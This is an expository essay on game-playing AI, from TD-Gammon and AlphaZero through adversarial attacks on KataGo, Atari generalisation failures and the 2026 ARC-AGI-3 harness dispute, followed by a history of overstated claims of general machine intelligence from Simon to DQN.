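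The network started with only the locations of the pieces, and after 200,000 games it matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. With some hand-made features added, it played nearly as well as the best people. A late version lost a 40-game session by one point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts changed how they played certain opening rolls after studying its choices.

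Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, told Tesauro that he had built "a smart machine" which learned from experience much as people do. Tesauro himself was more cautious. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he had used backgammon as a case study to examine whether the method could handle complex real-world problems. By 1995 he considered it a promising general-purpose technique and suggested robot control and financial trading as possible uses. But he cautioned that it might not be possible to simulate such tasks completely, as it is with a game, and he recommended starting with problems that a computer could mostly simulate. The method's most famous later successes were in problems of that kind, namely other board games and video games.

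### AlphaZero's loop

Go was harder for computers than chess because it has far more legal moves and nobody could write a good scoring formula for it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries out the likely moves and replies, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more time on the moves that keep scoring well.

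Suppose the network gives one move a 60% probability and another 10%. The search plays out the first move, finds that it loses a large group of stones, and favours the second instead. AlphaZero plays the second move and stores how strongly the search favoured each move. Training later adjusts the network to favour the second move before any search, and adjusts its estimates of who will win to fit the results of the finished games. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

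Every part of this loop relies on the rules. The search needs the legal moves and an exact simulator, the estimates need a clear result, and the loop needs millions of games.

DeepMind's researchers presented AlphaZero as a step towards a system that could master any game, and the company's head, Demis Hassabis, hoped that such methods would eventually help with problems like protein folding. Ju, Wu and colleagues note in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that others have used the method to reach superhuman play in Hex and Gomoku, and researchers have adapted it to video games and to parts of science and mathematics. But each game required its own training, and a network trained on Go can't play chess.

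In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created the strongest freely available Go program, says he thinks DeepMind deliberately avoided tricks that would work for only one game. He says this left many easy improvements for anyone who only wanted to play Go. One was to give the network information from the whole board at once, because a fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite corner. With such changes, KataGo learned far more efficiently than DeepMind's original program.

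### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

By 2022 KataGo was much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for its weaknesses by training a second program, the attacker, solely to beat it.

KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It trained with an AlphaZero-style loop, except that it learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

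The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

They trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious flaw. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

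KataGo's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers per move. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it won 97% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting Wang and colleagues judged to be well above the best human level. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

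People could also learn the trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players used the same idea against several other leading programs.

Wu explains the flaw using the way players judge whether a group of stones is safe. A group can't be captured if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. Some apparent eyes are false, and players can usually spot them by checking who holds the four diagonally adjacent points. This rule of thumb can fail for a group that loops around and connects to itself. People learn the exception from a few examples, but Wu believes networks learn patterns that work for ordinary groups and wrongly apply them to loops.

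Years of victories had not exposed this weakness, because strong players hardly ever build such rings. If a ring of the right kind turned up once in 100,000 ordinary games, a program could play 1,000 games against professionals with only about a 1% chance of meeting one. Self-play didn't help much either, because both sides used the same network and neither rated a ring as worth aiming for. Tesauro had warned of a similar problem in 1995. Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, had already found that other AlphaZero-style programs misjudged these groups, but the attacker was the first program built to steer games towards them.

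Exact rules did not protect KataGo either. It had a perfect simulator and could check any sequence of moves, but there are far too many to check them all, so its network selected which ones to examine. A good record against strong opponents shows that a program handles the positions those opponents bring about, but someone trying to make it fail will choose different positions.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

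In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own defence, with more training of the same sort. The second was a nine-round contest in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual type.

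| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings. To a person, the rings looked much alike and were no harder to deal with than the original, but each defence that had worked on one failed on the next. Another attacker exploited a flaw unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

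The defences did make attacks harder. A second attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But its training used less than 5% as much computing as the defender's, so an attacker trained with more computing might do better. Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause.

Ju and colleagues have since reported better results for a network that mixes the two types. It cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games supplied by Wang's team, and the earlier defences also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

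Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples. KataGo has also moved to transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this has reduced misreadings of complicated fights, but only a newly trained attacker could show whether rings still defeat KataGo.

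In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 by more conventional means. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he avoided fights and secured territory in the deciding game. He started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Go expert on Wang's team had used the ring trick to beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

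## What happened when video games were slightly changed

Researchers had to build an opponent specifically to expose KataGo's weakness with rings. Programs that learned to play video games could fail after much smaller changes that weren't designed to defeat them, such as moving a paddle a few pixels higher on the screen. Researchers can edit a video game one detail at a time, which makes it easier to find out what a program has learned.

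### How DeepMind's Atari agent learned

In February 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Tesauro's backgammon program had also learned this way, but its input gave the location of every piece. DQN received only the screen image, the score and a list of joystick actions, as Kumaran and Hassabis explained in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015).

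DeepMind shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four frames together, because a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. For each joystick action, the network estimated the total reward that would follow, which is the "Q" in DQN. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried a random one in case it turned out better.

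Training then moved the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

```
target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)
```

Here r is the reward the action just earned, and γ (gamma), which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose DQN moves the paddle left in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The move earns nothing immediately, so r is 0. If the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 5, the target is 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. If the network estimated only 4 for moving left, training raises that estimate toward the target. TD-Gammon corrected its early estimates with later ones in much the same way.

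DQN also stored its recent play and trained on randomly chosen moments from it, because successive frames are too similar to be good training data. When DeepMind turned this feature off, performance dropped severely.

The games had very different scoring systems, so DeepMind put every result on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%:

```
result = 100 × (DQN - random) / (human - random)
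```

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's lead over random play was 399.5 points and the tester's was 30.1, so DQN's result was about 1,327% of the tester's. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past several hazards before earning any points, DQN got 0%. It exceeded 75% of the tester's level in more than half of the games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, and DQN for the equivalent of about 38 days.

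Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" of its kind, and went on to imagine asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The method was general in that DeepMind used the same network design and training settings for every game, which was new and impressive. But it trained a separate network for each game, as Google DeepMind (2016) later noted. The result was 49 networks that could each play only one game, so the network trained on Breakout couldn't play Pong.

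DeepMind also tested each network on the same game it had practised, with small variations in how the game began, so a high score could come either from understanding how balls bounce or from learning which way to push the joystick when the screen looked a certain way.

### Moving the paddle

Kumaran and Hassabis had pointed out that people pick up Breakout quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious tested whether a trained network had acquired similar knowledge. They used A3C, a successor to DQN that learns from several copies of a game at once. They trained it on ordinary Breakout, then gave it altered versions with no further training.

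One version raised the paddle slightly. Another put a solid wall in the middle of the screen, and a third kept moving the target bricks to random places. In a version without bricks, the player had to keep several balls in the air. The ball bounced as before in every version, so a player who understood the original game had little to relearn.

A3C did badly on the altered versions of Breakout. Kansky and colleagues explained that what it had learned in ordinary Breakout no longer applied. Its training had not required it to represent the ball, paddle and wall as separate things, because the same arrangement of pixels always called for the same response.

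Vicarious's own program did better than A3C on every version. It learned rules about what happens when objects touch, then used them to plan which bricks to hit. The scoring favored A3C, averaging its best two training attempts out of five but all five for Vicarious's program. However, A3C was at a disadvantage because it had to work from pixels, while Vicarious's program started with a list of the objects on the screen. Finding those objects is a large part of the problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that A3C was brittle, but weaker evidence that Vicarious had a general remedy.

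### Measuring the generalisation gap

A few hand-made variations can expose a failure without showing how common it is. To measure this, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a game called CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal. The coin is the only reward, and each attempt lasts at most 1,000 time steps.

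A program generates each CoinRun level from a number, so researchers can have as many levels as they like. They can train an agent on one set and test it on levels it has never seen. The difference is the generalisation gap:

```
generalisation gap = training score - test score
```

After training on 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues' larger network collected the coin on about 99% of those levels but only about 80% of new ones. Anyone who saw only the training score would have thought the agent had almost mastered the game.

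The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew. It was substantial below about 4,000 levels, and a small gap remained even at 16,000. An agent trained on a hundred levels can do well by memorising what to do in each. When there are thousands, it does better by learning something that works in all of them, such as jumping when there is a hole ahead. Engineers who train robots in simulation vary the simulated conditions for the same reason. In a follow-up with 16 generated games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in most of the games.

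DQN's testers couldn't have measured such a gap, because they had no separate set of levels. CoinRun has one, but its training and test levels come from the same generator, so anything the generator never varies stays untested. It always put the coin at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, agents trained on the original levels often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and testing them on more ordinary CoinRun levels would not have revealed this.

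### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI and DeepMind also applied reinforcement learning to two games that professionals play for large prizes. Both are much harder than Breakout. Players act in real time, can't see most of what the enemy is doing, and may have to wait many minutes to find out whether a decision was good.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on one team and learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It received the state of the game as thousands of numbers through a software interface, so it didn't have to interpret a screen.

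In June 2018, OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2 in which both teams had to use the same five heroes and could not use several items and tactics. By August, OpenAI had removed many of these restrictions and allowed 18 heroes. OpenAI Five won its first two games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. It lost the third, in which the audience chose a poor combination of heroes for it. Later that month, it lost both of its games against professionals at the world championship.

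In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The match still allowed only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

An earlier OpenAI program, which played Dota 2 one-on-one, better shows what repeated play can expose. It beat several leading professionals in August 2017, but when OpenAI let other people try, they soon found ways to win. One trick was to lure the program's computer-controlled troops into chasing the player around the map. Strong opponents had little reason to play like that, so the program had rarely faced it.

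DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds a base and an army. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. These games used one map and one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could view the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera. DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so neither player could study one version and then play it again.

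MaNa played AlphaStar again in January 2019, this time against a new version that had to use the camera. He repeatedly sent a small force to attack its base, and each time AlphaStar brought its whole army home to defend. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army and won. The new version had trained for only about a week, so the camera alone may not explain its defeat. An experienced human would probably have left a few defenders at home after the second or third attack, but AlphaStar did not learn during a game.

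DeepMind responded partly by training programs called "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main AlphaStar agents, much as Wang's team later did against KataGo. It also added the other races and more maps, and limited how fast AlphaStar could act. By October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's public server, using a separate network for each race.

Although the games were restricted, OpenAI and DeepMind still showed that reinforcement learning could handle long games with hidden information, which many researchers had doubted. But neither company's program could play the other's game, and OpenAI Five would have needed more training to use heroes it had never practised.

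### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Current general-purpose models, by contrast, start a new game with knowledge from enormous amounts of text and other training, and they can reason about what they see before acting. The best public test of whether this helps is a set of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and competitions, launched the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

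Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. They also deliberately made the private games used for official scores different from the 25 public ones, which should make it harder to succeed by practising on the public games.

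François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, is more interested in how efficiently a system learns than in how skilled it already is, so the score depends on the number of actions:

```
level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)²
```

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones. A system could not practice for millions of frames here, as DQN did, because a run normally ends once the system has used five times as many actions as a typical human.

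ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. It tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept only games that at least two of them completed. The human baseline for each level comes from people who finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

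At launch, the best model scored 0.5%, which ARC Prize presented as a large remaining gap between AI and people. That gap lasted only a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model scored 30.2% two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for its new model.

### The dispute over memory

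Part of the jump came from the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize's standard harness gave every model the same simple interface. It kept the notes a model wrote in its replies but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn because the test harness discarded its private reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders ran the model with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that preserved the private reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model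 produced about a sixth as much text.

In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objected to any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that developers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize had good reason to worry about specially built harnesses, which can evidently be brittle in the same way as programs. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

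ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses each company's general memory settings. The table combines the foundation's figures with those in *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) report on its December results.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
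| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score in December, 81.2%. It also appears in ARC Prize's *Results* with a score of 97.7%, with no harness specified.

Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In a fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness.

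But the headline overstates the harness's contribution. The adapter contains no information about the games, and an older model with similar settings reached only 38.3% on the easier public set. Human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter score is the better guide to how well the complete system can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score is a useful warning, because a company that puts the same model into software with a poor memory may get a much weaker agent.

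### Which failures remain

The best systems of 2026 have overcome the most important failure of the Atari agents. One trained model can now work out the rules and goals of dozens of unfamiliar games and win them without retraining. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average used about half as many. It wrote compact notes about the objects, the rules and its plans in its own shorthand. Kansky's team had wanted a program to learn how a game works and plan from that knowledge, but they had to supply it with the objects, which Astra had to find in the grid itself.

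A system that can do this would probably not fail just because somebody had raised a paddle a few pixels, at least if it had time to think between moves. There is also evidence from ordinary games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored so poorly on the standard harness, had completed Pokémon FireRed. The model also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the period covered by its training data.

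It is unclear how much the models had practised on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data, deliberately or not, covered its two earlier benchmarks thoroughly. It found that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. ARC-AGI-3's public and private games are deliberately different, so this kind of exposure is a less likely explanation for a near-perfect score, but training on large numbers of invented games could still help.

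The ability is also far from universal. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October, although both do well on its older puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 still has many of the features that make board games convenient for a program. Nothing moves until the player acts, there are only a few kinds of action, and every level has a definite winning position. The test therefore doesn't measure the quick reactions needed in StarCraft II, or performance on tasks where people disagree about what counts as success. ARC Prize accepts that the games lack the "complexity and open-endedness of the real world" and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It is developing a successor with tasks that require new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

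## How people moved from a performance to a claim of general ability

Early AI researchers and the journalists who covered them often made less careful claims than ARC Prize has made about GPT-6 Astra. In 1957, when programs could prove simple logic theorems and play chess poorly, one of the field's founders announced that machines could already think.

### Who claimed what

Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The talk was joint work with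 Allen Newell and was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Simon and Newell's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. In 1958, after writing a chess program with Cliff Shaw, they added that their predictions required only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. A computer beat the world champion thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

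The most notorious claim is attributed to Marvin Minsky, though he may never have made it. Darrach (1970) wrote *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about Shakey (he misspelled the name), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He quoted Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky said the quotation was made up.

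Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, gives good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's own writing is more reliable evidence, and it also makes bold predictions. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem of creating AI to take one generation to solve.

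According to Muehlhauser, the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that could make money in narrow fields. But some promoters claimed much more. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck described a Japanese project to build a new kind of computer. The book's jacket promised machines that could "make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word". Inside, Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined a robot that would listen to an old person's stories for ever without getting bored.

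Some builders were at least sometimes cautious. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1972 that the success of Evans's program for solving IQ-test puzzles "does not prove anything, in a strict sense" about how human intelligence works, and that nobody could propose the program as a complete model of general intelligence.

The best-known claims range from success in one small world to general intelligence:

| Date | Who | Claim | Kind |
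|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Programs will come to handle the whole range of human problems | Method will extend |
| 1959 | Samuel | The principles behind the draughts program apply to many other situations | Method will extend |
| 1970 | Darrach | Shakey has "a mind of its own" | General intelligence |
| 1971 | Winograd | SHRDLU's language programs do not depend on any special subject | Method will extend |
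| 1979 | Yu and colleagues | MYCIN prescribes for meningitis about as well as specialists | Works in its world |
| 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Computers will soon reason, judge and understand speech | Method will extend |
| 2015 | Kumaran and Hassabis | DQN is a general-purpose learning agent | Method will extend |

The builders' boldest claims were mostly forecasts of what their methods would achieve. Simon came closest to claiming general intelligence, but even he expected machines to handle the full range of human problems only in the future. A journalist, rather than a builder, credited an existing machine with a general mind. The DQN claim is harder to classify, because a casual reader could easily mistake a description of the learning method for a description of the trained networks.

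### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Darrach described watching Shakey stop in front of a platform that it had to reach. He thought its wheels were too small to climb up, and then got gooseflesh as he realised that the robot "is thinking the same thing I am thinking!" Shakey fetched a ramp. Darrach commented that the task would challenge a lively four-year-old. (Raphael said the team never demonstrated anything for him, so the scene may be invented.)

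People make the mistake that the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes as confusing performance with competence when they see a machine do one task and assume it has the other abilities a person would have. Shakey worked out how to use a ramp, but it could not recognise its mother or ask for lunch, as a four-year-old who solved the same problem could. Similarly, if a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we can safely assume that the person knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that it isn't food. A program that produces the same caption may have none of this knowledge.

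*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why a person's skill at chess is evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. A chess program can get its skill from its programmers instead. In that case, Chollet argues, the intelligence is the programmers', and observers who attribute it to the program have confused the process of creating a skill with the product.

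A program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra problems shows how large the difference can be. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), gives this example of the kind of problem it could handle. Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father. In two years, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill. Their three ages add up to 92. How old is Bill? If B, F and U stand for the ages of Bill, his father and the uncle, the problem comes down to three equations:

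```
U = 2F
F + 2 = 3(B + 2)
B + F + U = 92
```

Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56. Most students find writing the equations harder than solving them, and a student who can write them obviously understands the story. Bobrow's program used what Minsky called "tricks". It relied on the guess that "is" usually means "equals". It treated "Bill's father's uncle" as a label, and had no information connecting age with time. Changing "three times" to "half" makes Bill 38 and his father 18, which a student would object to but the equations allow.

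Minsky didn't think this settled whether Bobrow's program understood anything. He asked whether several hundred thousand tricks might be enough if a few hundred weren't. That is a fair question, and language models have made it harder to dismiss, but it is about a much larger program. Bobrow's had a few hundred tricks, and its correct answers didn't show how few it had.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, an imitation psychotherapist, in the mid-1960s. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence into pieces and put some of them into a stock reply. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could take whatever stood between "you" and "me" and ask, "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule would work just as well with a made-up verb. When ELIZA found no keyword, it could reply with a phrase such as "please go on".

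Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy for ELIZA because patients will accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. The same reply from a travel agent would be alarming. The therapist's role therefore encouraged users to explain away ELIZA's lack of knowledge, whereas SHRDLU's table limited what the program had to know.

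Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. This suggests that people can respond to a program as if it were a person even when they know it isn't one, though it doesn't show that she thought ELIZA was generally intelligent.

### Buying a high score

Chollet's second objection to judging a system by its skill is that a builder can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving the system enough built-in knowledge or practice. The score then hides how well the system would cope with anything new. MYCIN's builders supplied knowledge in the form of rules, while the builders of OpenAI Five and DQN relied on practice. DQN needed roughly 450 times as much practice as the human tester, even on Atari games where it only matched the tester.

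Chollet proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much experience it needs and how hard the tasks are. By this standard, no score on a single task can demonstrate intelligence.

AI researchers have often complained that critics keep changing the test for intelligence. McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics answered that it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because skill at the game had never been the right test.

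Chollet's argument has limits. He agrees that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A company that only wants its computer orders checked, for example, has no reason to care how the checking program got its skill. Training can also produce more than one skill at a time. Developers gave current language models an enormous amount of training, and the best of them can now learn unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people need. Extensive training is therefore a good reason to test a system on something new, but it doesn't show that the system will fail.

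### Programs with a part called UNDERSTAND

Programmers can also mislead themselves through the names they choose. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who wrote XCON) attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, such as naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". A researcher who does this, he wrote, has assumed what he was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

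The instructions inside SHRDLU make a good test case. The first line below is a goal from Winograd's program in slightly simplified form, and the second is the same goal with McDermott's kind of names:

```
(GOAL (IS ?X BLOCK))
(G0034 (G0035 ?X G0036))
```

If the programmer replaced the names throughout the program with labels such as G0036, the program would find the same blocks as before. A reader would then have to look at what the program does with G0036 before deciding whether it knows what a block is. Herbert Simon had made much the same point about ownership when he noted that SHRDLU only checked for the label "owned".

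Replacing the suggestive names in a program with meaningless labels such as G0034 can't prove that the program lacks understanding, because a complete description of a human brain written with those labels would look just as mindless. McDermott's method only removes names that should never have counted as evidence of understanding, so the researcher still has to supply other evidence.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same habit in how people talk about finished systems. An IBM executive said that Watson, the company's question-answering program, could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said that the program had "thought it would win" only towards the end of one match. Silver meant that the network's estimate of its winning chances had risen, but a newspaper reader might imagine something more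 like a nervous human player.

Researchers also name their tests after the abilities they hope to measure. When programs beat human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, headlines followed about computers that read better than people. But many of these tests contained statistical patterns that let a program find the right answer without having the ability named in the title. Language models have become far better readers since Mitchell wrote, but the evidence for that has to come from what they can do with a text, not from the name of a test.

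### The first step and the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, called the next mistake the first-step fallacy. Hubert Dreyfus, whom Mitchell quotes, described it as the belief that AI has been "inching along a continuum" since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

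Bar-Hillel had seen this happen in his own field, machine translation. In the first year of research, people solved many problems quickly, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was close. He later explained that they had solved the easiest problems first. Suppose a team learns to handle 80 out of 100 kinds of sentence in a year. At that rate, it would finish in three more months. But if the remaining 20 kinds require knowledge of the world, as Winograd's sentences about the councilmen do, the team's method may never handle them. American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary.

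The same thing happened faster with Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. It proved a basic theorem about triangles with two equal sides. One eminent reviewer said the greatest mathematicians had missed its method for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter pointed out that three years earlier most people had doubted that such a program would exist by then. He wrote that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

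The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's book for The New York Review of Books in 1973, thought these forecasts were more than publicity. He thought they rested on a principle built into AI research, that going from simple problems to complex ones "is just moving from less to more". Dreyfus rejected the principle, but Williams was unconvinced by his proof that it must fail, and wanted experiments on simpler animals and partial abilities to find out which parts of intelligence can be separated.

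Some first steps do lead to more general systems. Minsky and Papert, just after their cautious remarks about Evans's program, called having a theory like his "a necessary and important step". Mitchell lists Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as systems that people have hailed as steps towards broader AI. Deep Blue's method of searching through chess moves did not grow into anything general, whereas GPT-3's successors can do an enormous variety of tasks. Calling a system a step towards broader AI was therefore accurate for GPT-3 but not for Deep Blue, and nobody could tell this from the description alone. To tell, a researcher needs a reason to think the method will still work without the simplifications, which is what Steve Hanks asked for in the Tileworld debate.

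### Demonstrations, money and the press

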